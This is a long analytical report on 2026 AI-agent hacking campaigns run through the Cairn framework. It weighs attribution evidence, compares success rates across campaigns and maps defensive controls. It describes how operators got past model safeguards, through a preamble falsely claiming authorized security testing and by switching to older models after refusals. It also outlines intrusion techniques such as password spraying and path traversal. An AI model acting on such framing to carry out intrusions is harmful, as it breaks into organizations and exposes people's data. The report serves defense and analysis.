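Each claim can be true without the next. A Chinese speaker might live outside China, and a thief in China might not be a spy. A chip company could pay someone to steal a rival's plans, which would be intelligence collection without state involvement. Unit 42's judgment covers the second and third claims, that the attackers were in China and were collecting intelligence. The "STA" in the cluster's label marks the fourth, state involvement, as only a working hypothesis.

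The table gives a rough rating of how far each piece of evidence supports each claim.

| Evidence | Read Chinese | In or linked to China | Collecting intelligence | Directed by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language instructions | Strong | Some | None | None |
| Chinese AI models | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Hong Kong server | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Choice of targets | Weak | Some | Fairly strong | Some |

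### The Chinese-language instructions

Zorz reported that the attackers added a preamble in Chinese to Cairn's prompts, claiming that every job was authorized security testing. People usually write instructions in a language they read well, so this is good evidence for the first claim. But an attacker could have copied the preamble from a forum. The language of the goals would be better evidence, because someone had to write a new goal for each task, but neither Zorz nor EconoTimes specifies it.

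It seems unlikely that someone wrote the preamble in Chinese to mislead investigators. Any modern chatbot could have translated the paragraph, but the preamble was written for an AI model, so a faker would have needed to expect investigators to find it.

Language is weaker evidence of location, because Singapore and many emigrants also use Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* covers a different AI-run attack, on government agencies in the Asia-Pacific region. The security company Dream found strong evidence that those attackers used Simplified Chinese, but it did not attribute the attack to any particular group.

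An attacker's language is not evidence of their purpose. The attacker in Unit 42's July case was a Chinese speaker in the mainland city of Zhuhai who used DeepSeek. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Unit 42's Andy Piazza called this person "an opportunistic exploit operator". The first two claims were true of that attacker, but Piazza's description doesn't suggest a spy.

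### The Chinese models and the Hong Kong server

Anyone can download the models. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 under the MIT license (Sivesind, *Alert*, 2026), which lets people use and change the model for almost any purpose. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM 5.2 to help with hacking.

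State-linked groups use these models too. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) reports research by the security company TeamT5, which found experienced operators using Chinese models with limited safeguards for reconnaissance and writing malware. The use of these models is therefore about as consistent with a criminal as with a state operator.

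The server's location in Hong Kong is even weaker evidence, because people anywhere can rent a server there and attackers often rent abroad to hide where they are. EconoTimes doesn't list the server among the evidence Unit 42 cited, so the researchers may have given it little weight. The hosting company's payment records would be more useful than the location if the attackers paid by a traceable method.

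### The operators' working hours

Working hours were part of the case against CL-STA-1087, but neither Zorz nor EconoTimes mentions them. Analysts look for a daily gap when the attackers seem to be asleep and work out which time zone it fits. AI agents make this harder because they can work without a break. In the Cairn case that Amazon investigated, they ran for 16 hours straight, Greig reported.

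Operators still have to sleep, though, and Cairn's logs should show when they entered each of the 25 goals and any hints. If all those times fell between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Beijing, that would be modest evidence for the second claim. It would not be conclusive, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share Beijing's time, and an operator can schedule tasks in advance.

### The choice of targets

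The targets are the best evidence of the campaign's purpose. Most work on semiconductors, defense or human rights. A criminal can extort a chipmaker by threatening to publish its designs, but has much less to gain from a small human rights group. A government, however, might badly want to know whom that group talks to.

A group that the security company Proofpoint considers aligned with China has pursued this kind of target before (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). In July 2026 the group impersonated prominent economists and a former White House official to trick AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms into giving up their passwords. Proofpoint had earlier seen it target people at American and Japanese think tanks, defense contractors and universities.

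Precedents like this are partly circular. Analysts often attribute an attack on a think tank to China partly because China is interested in think tanks, and the attack then becomes a precedent for the next attribution. Other governments also spy on chipmakers and defense experts.

Knowing what the four civil-society targets work on would help show whether the campaign was Chinese intelligence collection. Few governments other than China's would care enough to attack all four if they work on Tibet or the treatment of Uyghurs, but the link to China would be much weaker if they work on, for example, prisons in Latin America. Unit 42 presumably knows what they work on, but that detail isn't in the press accounts.

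The teachers' union fits intelligence collection less well. More than a million personal records would clearly be valuable to a thief who sells data. Spies also want such records. American officials blamed China for the theft of over 20 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, but those included background checks on people with security clearances. Teachers are less interesting to a foreign intelligence service, though some are married to soldiers or officials. The operator may also have picked the union because it was easy to break into.

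The overwritten ballot document at the standards body is also odd, because collecting intelligence only requires reading documents, but the change may have been a test.

Even attacks on governments don't prove that another government sponsored them. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a Chinese-speaking Cairn user who attacked defense ministries, but the researchers judged that this user was after money.

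### Spying without orders

The third and fourth claims are hard to tell apart in China because private companies do some of the hacking. In December 2025, Britain sanctioned two China-based companies, alleging that they supported Chinese state-linked cyber operations. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that another company, i-Soon, hacked some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell those agencies what it had stolen.

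If the Cairn operators were contractors gathering intelligence to sell to a state that hadn't asked for it, their target list would look much the same as if the state had directed them, because they would steal what it was likely to buy. To show that a state directed the work, investigators would need evidence such as an order, a payment or a message between the operator and an official.

### A calculation with invented numbers

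Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a state group did it ÷ chance of the evidence if a criminal group did it)

When both kinds of group are equally likely to produce the evidence, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 100 Chinese-speaking groups could have run the operations, 20 working for a state and 80 criminal. Nine in ten groups of each kind write their instructions in Chinese, and half of those use Chinese models. Two-thirds of the remaining state groups would choose targets like these, compared with only one in 12 of the remaining criminal groups. The table shows how many groups still fit after each piece of evidence.

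| Evidence so far | State groups | Criminal groups | Odds of state to criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 1 to 4 |
| Instructions in Chinese | 18 | 72 | 1 to 4 |
| Chinese models | 9 | 36 | 1 to 4 |
| Choice of targets | 6 | 3 | 2 to 1 |

The first two pieces of evidence rule out 55 groups but leave the chance that a state group ran the campaign at 20 percent. The choice of targets raises it to 67 percent. That result depends heavily on how rarely criminals choose such targets. If a quarter of the remaining criminal groups would choose them, nine of those groups would be left instead of three, and the chance of a state group would be only 40 percent.

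Snorre found more than 20 Cairn panels that appeared malicious. All of them seemed to belong to people after money, and Snorre saw no obvious state activity. This suggests most malicious users of Cairn are criminals, so starting odds of 1 to 4 may overstate the likelihood of a state attacker. But Snorre could only look inside panels that their owners had left open, and assumed state attackers would know how to secure theirs.

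### One operator or a small team

Unit 42 thought that one operator or a small team probably ran the whole campaign, but attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks would once have implied a large staff. If each organization took a skilled person a week, the work would have needed about ten people. Few criminal groups could keep ten skilled people on targets that offered so little money, so a staff that large would have been some evidence that a state ran the campaign.

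With automation, that inference mostly no longer holds. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used ARTEX, another agent framework. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a single operator directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, or about 18 a day, compared with an average of between one and two a day for the Cairn operators.

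But ten people could also have attacked 19 organizations in two weeks, so the pace doesn't show that only one person was involved. Investigators could check whether the goals are phrased in similar ways, or whether someone was typing at every hour of the day. The press accounts don't explain why Unit 42 thinks it was "probably one operator or a small team", so that view is plausible but hard to check.

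A single operator could still have had an organization choosing the targets and maintaining the tools. For example, someone gathered the VPN addresses and group passwords for the semiconductor equipment supplier, and that person may never have used Cairn. The number of people operating Cairn is therefore weak evidence for or against the fourth claim.

### Two weeks or two months

Zorz mentions both the two weeks and a span of August and September. The simplest explanation is that the two weeks were a burst of activity within a longer period. The operators may have made their first attempts on all 19 organizations in those two weeks and run the other operations, including some of the retries, before or after them.

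All 25 operations could also have fitted into two weeks spanning the end of August, such as 25 August to 7 September. Even if each had lasted 50 hours, fewer than four would have been running at once on average. But EconoTimes wrote "from August through September", which suggests a longer span, so the first explanation is more likely.

### Responses from China, the AI companies and other analysts

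The Chinese government, Zhipu and DeepSeek do not appear to have responded publicly to the Cairn report. Zhipu also did not respond to a request for comment from Axios in June for an article about hackers' interest in GLM 5.2.

The Chinese government's replies to similar accusations indicate how it would respond to this one. In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its AI for hacking. The foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report but criticized "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025) gives the standard position that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. Feng's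 *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) reports that Lin repeated this position in August 2026, after American authorities seized internet domains that they linked to Chinese state hackers.

The ministry would probably deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so a denial would be weak evidence against it. But the complaint about missing evidence is sometimes fair. Anthropic claimed high confidence, but its report did not disclose how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star. Unit 42 claimed less confidence and gave at least an outline of its reasons.

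No outside analyst appears to have publicly disputed Unit 42's attribution or confirmed it from separate evidence. Jones called the attackers a "suspected China-nexus threat group" in the first sentence of his article, but the headline omitted "suspected".

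## How the case compares with other reported AI-run attacks

Between September and November 2026, research teams at five other companies (Gambit Security, NorForge, VULONE, Google and Amazon) described attackers using Cairn. All five companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when readers worry about attacks, as Unit 42's parent company does. But four of the teams examined attackers' servers themselves rather than relying on Unit 42's evidence. Their accounts confirm that people use Cairn for real break-ins, though they don't confirm any of Unit 42's 10 breaches.

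### Online retailers

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described an operator who had been attacking online retailers for money since July. Gambit recovered the operator's staging server, the machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree.

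The damage is much better documented than in Unit 42's case. Gambit found the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards, taken from two companies. The attacker had also planted skimmers, scripts that copy card numbers as customers type them, on five companies' websites. The attacker's instructions included cleanup steps that could delete a company's data, and that did delete data in some breaches.

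Cairn was one of three programs used in this operation. It carried out break-ins, while Strix, another open-source testing tool, searched for weaknesses and Hermes Agent coordinated the work. The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, an average of about 7.5 per session. Many were a few words long, such as an order to read a report and start. Press accounts of Unit 42's report include no comparable figure.

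The attacks were cheap. The operator's own review of 101 completed scans found an average cost of $25.46, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. At that average, Unit 42's 25 operations would have cost about $640 in model fees, although a 50-hour operation could easily cost more than a typical scan. Almost anyone could therefore afford a campaign like this, so its scale is little evidence of the attackers' budget.

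For Gambit, Sela also checked the AI's own reports of success against the stolen data on the server and skimmers still running on victims' websites. These checks confirmed a substantial part of the claims. That is some reason to trust the logs in Unit 42's case too, but a stolen card file is easier to verify than a claim of access to a database.

### The reports of more than 100 breached companies

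On 20 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three threat actors were using Cairn for lasting access and financial theft. The article appears to draw on Snorre's study for NorForge, published a day earlier.

EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes an operator who tried to breach more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September, and breached sites belonging to over 100 companies. Most were online stores. Reuters could not determine whether the operator stole any data.

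Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) attributes the 1,200 attempts to NorForge and puts the cost at around $5 per project. The operator is probably the Chinese-speaking group in Snorre's study that had 14 open panels and mainly attacked organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Treating all these reports as separate campaigns would mean counting the same victims several times.

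The operator Gambit described may also belong to this group. Both wrote in Chinese and attacked online stores. The wave that Reuters described began three days after Gambit published its findings and moved to have the attacker's servers taken down, so the operator could have rebuilt elsewhere. But online stores are an obvious target for any card thief, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Government ministries and a bicycle brand

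A tip led VULONE's researchers to a server in Singapore that was publishing its temporary files on the internet. They preserved 16.4 gigabytes of data, including records of 66 Cairn projects against named organizations between 24 September and 14 October.

According to VULONE, the agents gained some level of access in 48 of the 66 projects. They gained full control of a machine in six, could run commands with fewer rights in 39, and got as far as a web shell in the other three.

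VULONE found no evidence of state sponsorship, although some of the targets would probably suggest a government attacker: Vietnam's defense ministry, Taiwan's legislature and Indonesia's State Intelligence Agency. The same operator also attacked payment companies, a car-rental firm and a bicycle brand, and avoided paying full price for AI models by rotating through subscription accounts and 16 identities on a coding service.

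Unit 42's campaign would likewise look less like espionage if the undescribed organizations on its target list turned out to be online shops.

VULONE counted more than 753,000 requests to the open server from 19,307 internet addresses, and at least one other party was downloading the same databases. If the attackers in Unit 42's case also left their logs exposed, strangers could have collected whatever passwords and member records were in them.

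### Aerospace companies

Google's account is the least detailed of the five. Its researchers mentioned Cairn in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a long report on attackers' use of AI published on 16 November. Greig wrote that Google had seen Cairn used in intrusions at companies in the American aerospace sector. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, mentions a single intrusion, so the number of victims is unclear. The press coverage doesn't explain how Google knew which tool the attackers had used.

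On the same day, Google advertised its own AI security product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). The sighting is still useful because aerospace is closer than online retail to the semiconductor and defense targets Unit 42 reported.

### The unknown flaw at two universities

The Amazon case is the most detailed public account of Cairn at work against a small set of targets. Amazon found an open Cairn server on 10 September, and the activity on it had begun two days earlier and lasted about 48 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The operator had entered a list of internet addresses for East Asian universities outside mainland China, along with variations on the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on someone else's machine.

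Much of what the agents did next failed. In one operation, they took 148 actions over 16 hours against a database that was open to the internet, but never got in. Greig reported that they also tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that has been public since 2021.

In another operation, the agents spent more than six hours guessing passwords for 80 real usernames. None of the more than 30,000 combinations they tried worked. Ordinary password-guessing software has been able to run this kind of attack for decades, so the AI added little beyond deciding to try it.

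The agents then came across MONAI Label, an open-source program that helps researchers label medical images, and found a flaw in it that nobody had reported. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the program's interface, they could write files of their choice to the server, and they later gained full control of it, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026).

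The headline of Constantin (2026), *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, is accurate for the successful part, but the agents had also spent more than 22 hours on the two failed operations. A fairer summary is that they tried many things over two days and one of them worked very quickly.

The human operator then chose to send the agents through a tunnel into a second university's network, so the agents didn't run the whole campaign alone. Greig wrote that the attacker used the same flaw there, though according to Bureau of AI, Amazon inferred this.

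Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it could find no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. Such a search can't rule out that someone knew about the flaw and kept quiet, but either way no fix was available.

There is no reasonable doubt that the flaw in MONAI Label exists. The software's developers published an advisory that rated it critical. Greig reported that they had fixed it, while Bureau of AI wrote that the fix would come in the next release, so the corrected code may have existed before users could get it in a release. By 24 November, the flaw was on a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and American agencies had orders to patch it, according to Constantin. Unit 42's account of the attacks has no comparable outside confirmation.

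### Whether any of these attackers are the same people

No public account appears to link any of these operators to CL-STA-1238. The attacker that Amazon reported is the best candidate for a link, because the attack on the universities fell within the two months that Unit 42 described and Amazon also judged with moderate confidence that the attacker had a connection to China. Amazon based that judgment partly on the language of the prompts and on time settings that matched China's, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026).

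But many people write Chinese and live in that time zone. Coverage of Unit 42's report describes all but a few of the 19 targets, and none of those described is a university. The operator Amazon described left the control panel open, while the panel in Unit 42's image had a login page.

Gambit's operator used some of the same models but appears to be a card thief. VULONE's operator also seems to have wanted money, and worked mostly in October, from Singapore rather than Hong Kong. VULONE also ruled out a link to the "SOUL" campaign, which is presumably Gambit's case, since Gambit's operator gave Hermes a persona with that name. The aerospace companies in Google's report could overlap with Unit 42's victims in defense or advanced manufacturing, but too little is public to tell.

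The attackers' additions to Cairn would be a better basis for comparison. If Amazon's analysts found the skill pack "AIScan Runner Skills" and the same Chinese preamble about authorized testing on the server of whoever attacked the universities, a shared operator or supplier would become much more likely. Even then, two separate attackers could have got both from the same forum.

### More attacks or more complex ones

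Some agents can find and exploit an unknown flaw in minutes, which seems to contradict Unit 42's view that AI made the attacks broader but not more complex.

After the MONAI Label flaw went onto its list, CISA still held that AI agent frameworks make intrusions faster and broader but leave attackers' methods unchanged. AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) summarizes the late-November alert in which the agency took this position.

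Part of the disagreement is about what "complex" means. If it means using flaws that nobody knew about, the university attack was more complex than one that relies on old, published flaws. But the flaw was a path traversal, in which a program fails to keep users inside the folder meant for them. This type of flaw is very old, and security courses teach beginners to look for it. The agents found a new example, which is compatible with CISA's view that the methods haven't changed.

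Some of the flaws in Unit 42's own cases may have been just as new. If the teachers' union wrote its own code for creating accounts, the agents had to discover the fault in it themselves. The main difference is that a fault in the union's website exposes only the union, while the MONAI Label flaw exposes everyone who runs that program.

"Complex" can also mean that an attack needs many steps. In this sense, Gambit's evidence challenges Unit 42's view more than Amazon's evidence does. In one completed Cairn project, the agents took at least ten steps, each dependent on earlier ones, to get from a retailer's login page to a separate server that ran its blog. Sela thought most human attackers would be unlikely to stay that patient and creative in this kind of attack.

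A skilled human team could have done the same, as penetration testers are paid to do, but it would have charged far more than $25. When the price of a ten-step attack falls that far, criminals will use it against companies that weren't worth attacking before. The average attack can then become more complex even if the most complex attacks don't change.

Attacking more targets can also produce new discoveries, even if the agents' skill stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that agents have a 2 percent chance of finding an unknown flaw at any one target, and that the targets are independent. The chance of at least one discovery among *n* targets is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one target, about 40 percent for 25 and about 98 percent for 200. The university case fits this pattern, since the agents had failed elsewhere before they reached a specialized program that few people had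 probably checked for flaws.

The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Unit 42's statement is plausible as a description of its 25 operations. Amazon's case contradicts it only if it is read as a general rule that AI agents stick to known flaws. Amazon's case also matters for Unit 42's reassurance that familiar measures such as patching still work, because the universities had no patch to install.

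The university case is also only one success, and Amazon had good reason to publicize it. Nobody has reported how many other Cairn users looked for unknown flaws and found none.

### ARTEX and other frameworks

ARTEX, the framework that the group VAPOR PANDA used, has been more widely reported than Cairn. The FBI warned about it in November, and other attackers have used it against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, according to Greig. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had already published advice on such tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

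VAPOR PANDA's campaign resembles the one in Unit 42's report. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organizations, including American semiconductor and defense companies and think tanks, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Its targets also included foreign ministries on several continents. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, put the number of countries at 14.

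CrowdStrike had a firmer basis than Unit 42 for naming an attacker. It first identified VAPOR PANDA in February 2021, so it could compare the new attacks with more than five years of the group's earlier ones. Unit 42 had two months of activity and no named group to match it to. No one has published evidence that VAPOR PANDA also ran the Cairn operations, though the similar targets are a reason to ask.

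A human operator stayed involved in the ARTEX attacks, for example by telling the agents when to extract administrators' passwords and having them check which machines ran security software. Even so, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with, in a single intrusion. That is roughly the length of 10,000 novels, though much of it was probably the same records read repeatedly.

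Sela, who wrote Gambit's report, told Greig's publication that Cairn is more significant than ARTEX because it has no built-in structure for hacking. In this view, a general tool is harder to predict because it has no set approach to each job. That is plausible, but the difference may matter less once attackers add their own skill packs, as those in Unit 42's report did.

Besides Chinese speakers, Russian-speaking hackers have reportedly used such tools. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a system that Google calls "exploit_agent". Google found that it sacrificed stealth for speed and left many traces. The headline's "first" holds only if "fully automated" is read strictly, because Unit 42 had already used "autonomous" for attacks it reported in July.

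### The campaign that Unit 42 reported in July

In the July case, the attacker used DeepSeek and Hermes Agent against some of the more than 460 targets and attacked others by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organizations and could run commands on 11 other systems. All of those successes came from the manual attacks.

The AI's own attempts failed. In a session on 7 May, DeepSeek looked for systems with a particular known flaw and found one that seemed vulnerable, but could not exploit it because of how its owner had configured it. The model then researched other flaws and chose a popular automation program with over 25,000 copies visible in China. It sampled about 100 of them and probed roughly 40. Three ran a vulnerable version, but the attack also needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and the model did not find one.

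Unit 42 called the margin of failure narrow because systems with weaker settings would have let the agent in, but the same could be said of many attacks that defenses block. Still, the agent chose its own targets, abandoned a dead end and found a better option, and no instructions beyond the original task were recovered.

The attacker also tried American models, with less success. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The operator in the Gambit case met refusals from Anthropic's newer models and used an older one, Opus 4.6, instead. Refusals therefore made attackers work somewhat harder, but the models in the Cairn operations didn't refuse at all.

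Piazza told IT Brew after the July report that most AI attacks Unit 42 was seeing were "not very successful". By November, Unit 42 was reporting breaches at 10 of at least 19 organizations attacked. Better models may explain part of the change, since GLM 5.2 came out only in June, but the attackers also worked in different ways.

In the May session, the agent started with a flaw and looked for systems that had it. Most attempts of this kind fail because most systems don't have a given flaw. The Cairn operators started with an organization and let the agents look for any flaw in it for up to two days. An agent is much more likely to find some weakness in a company than one particular weakness in a particular program.

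### Comparing the success rates

The table compares the campaign Unit 42 reported with three others. "Under" appears where the publisher gave a specific count of successes but only a minimum number of targets.

| Campaign | Targets | Successes | Share | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, reported by Unit 42 | At least 19 organizations | 10 | 53% of the known targets | Unauthorized access or retrieval of data |
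| Cairn, reported by VULONE | 66 projects | 48 | 73% | At least a working session on a system |
| DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, reported by Unit 42 | Over 460 targets | 3 | Under 1% | Confirmed theft of data |
| ARTEX, reported by CrowdStrike | Over 200 organizations | 9 | Under 5% | Confirmed activity after a break-in |

The definition of success alone can change a success rate by a factor of about ten, so the difference in rates doesn't show that Cairn works about ten times better than ARTEX. If only full control of a machine counted, VULONE's operator would have succeeded in six of 66 projects, or 9 percent. In the July case, a definition as broad as the one for the Cairn campaign would also include the 11 systems where the attacker could run commands, raising the successes from three to 14 and the share to about 3 percent. If only successes by AI counted, the July share would be zero.

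CrowdStrike's count of nine includes only organizations where it confirmed that the attackers did something after getting in. Jones wrote that the attackers had installed a backdoor, a hidden way to return, at about nine. An organization where the agents found a working password and then moved on might count as breached for Unit 42 but not for CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike also published less than two weeks after the campaign began, when some of the attacks may still have been under way.

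The target counts also use different units. Unit 42 counted organizations in the Cairn case, while the more than 460 targets in July seem to include many individual machines. An attacker who probes 50 machines at one company and gets into one has a success rate of 2 percent by machine and 100 percent by company.

Missing records could also distort the rates. Of the 105 projects that Gambit counted, 57 had been deleted before anyone could analyze them. VULONE's 66 are "active" projects, so its operator may have deleted others. If the operator had deleted 34 failures, for example, the true rate would be 48 out of 100. In the July case, the attacker deleted a list of systems targeted in bulk, so the numbers of targets and successes are both uncertain.

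A fair comparison of the tools would need the same targets, models and amount of time for each, but the attackers gave their agents very different jobs. VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organizations, many of them government bodies or large companies that probably have security teams. The Cairn operators in Unit 42's report focused on far fewer, and for at least one target they gave the agents passwords at the start.

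## Which defenses the evidence supports

Unit 42 recommends controlling accounts and passwords more tightly, reducing the attack surface, and promptly installing the fixes that software makers release. Zorz summarized the first of these as "identity hygiene". An attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to misuse, such as login pages, file stores and forgotten sign-up forms. Security teams gave all this advice long before AI agents existed.

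### Advice and advertising

An organization can follow much of this advice without buying anything, by changing settings or switching off systems it no longer needs. But Unit 42 also advertises products, listing thirteen beside the Cairn report and stating in a comparable report that customers are "better protected from the threats described here" through certain products. Those products may well help, but a list of them isn't evidence that any would have stopped the Cairn operations.

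CISA, which has no products to sell, gives similar advice. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which names Cairn, lists limiting internet-facing systems, patching the riskiest flaws first, stronger logins and minimal permissions among the actions to take immediately. CISA has itself responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks, but a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies they affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

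Unit 42 was less reassuring in August, when it warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers and that organizations were unprepared (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Both statements can be true. A company with 200 web applications, one of them neglected, used to have a fair chance that no attacker would ever look at the neglected one. AI agents can look at all 200, so neglecting an application is more dangerous than it was, even though patching it works as well as it ever did.

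### Controls for each kind of flaw

The table matches the weaknesses in the campaign to controls that would have blocked or limited them.

| Weakness | Documented case | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable passwords | Standards body, semiconductor company | A second login factor and limits on failed attempts |
| Cloud storage that let anyone save files | Standards body | A login for every write |
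| Faulty account creation | Teachers' union | No session until the server has verified the user |
| Open registration endpoint | Defense-policy program | A login before the server returns stored records |
| Insecure direct object references | Unclear | A permission check on the server for every record |
| Mass assignment | Unclear | A fixed list of fields that users may change |
| Shared VPN passwords | Semiconductor equipment supplier | Individual credentials with a second factor |
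| New administrator accounts and a persistent API token | Semiconductor company | Review and revocation after an intrusion |
| Default passwords and old CVEs | Unclear | Changed defaults and prompt patching |

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a guessed password isn't enough to log in. Any kind of MFA would have hindered the password guessing in this campaign. CISA recommends a "phishing-resistant" kind, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine website. That kind matters most against fake login pages, which the press accounts don't mention.

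The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts per account. In the university attack that Amazon investigated, the agents tried more than 30,000 combinations on 80 usernames. NIST's limit would have stopped them after at most 8,000 attempts.

The limit is much less effective against password spraying. An attacker who tries five common passwords on each of 2,000 accounts makes 10,000 guesses, but no account has more than five failures. To catch this, the organization must count failures across all its accounts. It can also refuse common passwords when people choose them, which NIST also requires.

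**Cloud storage.** The standards body could have prevented the overwriting of its ballot document by requiring a login to save files. This would have applied what CISA calls least privilege, which means giving every account or program only the permissions it needs. Keeping earlier versions of each file would also have let staff see the change and undo it.

**Permission checks.** A firewall usually can't distinguish a hotel guest's request for their own bill from a request for a stranger's, so the hotel's software has to check whether the guest is allowed to see the bill. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, advises developers to make this check in every function that looks up a record by a number the user supplies.

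JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer attacks in Japan, gives the same advice. Its study of servers used in a series of attacks, *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), describes attackers taking apart Android apps to find the web addresses the apps use. They could then send requests to those addresses without the app. Checks inside the app can't stop such requests, so the server has to check whether each user may perform each action.

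**Fixed lists of fields.** OWASP also advises letting users change only the fields they are supposed to change. Under this advice, a library's website would accept a new reader's name and address and ignore anything else the reader's browser sent. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) records attackers creating accounts with the setting "is_admin=true", which a fixed list should block.

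Unit 42's three measures, at least in Zorz's summary, cover these last two controls poorly. An organization can't patch a fault in code it wrote itself until someone there finds it, so the advice should include testing, and the tools that attackers use could help. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) recommends automated testing to find such weaknesses before attackers do ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI).

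**VPN credentials.** When several people share a VPN password, the company can't tell from the logs which of them used it, and it can't cut off one person without changing the password for everyone. But in some older VPN products, the group password is only a first check, and each employee then logs in individually. The equipment supplier's exposure depended on whether it required that second login, and Zorz doesn't mention whether it did.

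### The semiconductor company, step by step

The intruders guessed a production credential at the semiconductor company, gained new administrator accounts and obtained a persistent API token. Several controls could have taken effect during these steps.

The agents had to reach the system's login before they could guess credentials. If the company had accepted logins to it only from its own network, the agents would first have needed another way into that network.

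The attack then moved to guessing passwords. At ten guesses a second, an attacker can try the 10,000 most common passwords in about 17 minutes, less time than the shortest Cairn operation took. NIST's limit of 100 failed guesses would have locked the account after ten seconds, with 1 percent of the list tried.

If the credential belonged to a person, a second factor would have stopped the agents even after they had the right password. But "production credential" could also mean a password that one program uses to log in to another, and a program can't respond to a code sent to a phone. For that kind of login, the company could have used a long random password, which is practically impossible to guess, and accepted it only from the machine that needed it.

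If the account had not had the right to create administrators, the intruders would have been left with one ordinary account. In advice about Handala, an Iranian-linked attacker, Unit 42 calls permanent administrator rights the greatest risk in attacks of this kind. It recommends "just-in-time" access, which gives people such rights for one task and then removes them. An alert for every new administrator account would also have been useful, because most companies create few of them.

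The last control is cleanup. Besides changing the guessed password, the staff would have had to list every account and token created since the break-in and revoke any that nobody could explain. This requires intact logs, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete them, so CISA advises sending copies to a separate, protected system.

Tokens that expire limit the damage from an incomplete cleanup. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that each work only for a narrow task. Unless the intruder can renew it, a stolen token that lasts an hour stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

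### What speed changes

Amazon's security chief CJ Moses warned that an agent that exploits an unknown flaw in minutes finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert", according to Greig. Triaging an alert means deciding whether to investigate it. Some companies do this around the clock, but many small organizations check alerts only on weekdays or have no alerts at all.

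The ARTEX cases support the same conclusion. According to the FBI, the agents produce noisy traffic that may set off alerts, but defenders have little time to respond to the alerts. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In the ransom case Unit 42 investigated, the attacker did in less than 10 hours what Unit 42 estimated would normally take human operators about two weeks.

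A delay can let the agents copy a lot of data. At ten records a second, an intruder in the teachers' union's database could copy 18,000 records in half an hour, and 288,000 during an eight-hour night. If the server blocked any account that read more than 1,000 records in a day, the copying would stop in under two minutes, even if no one was awake to respond. The flaw let the attackers create more accounts, so the server would also need a limit on new accounts.

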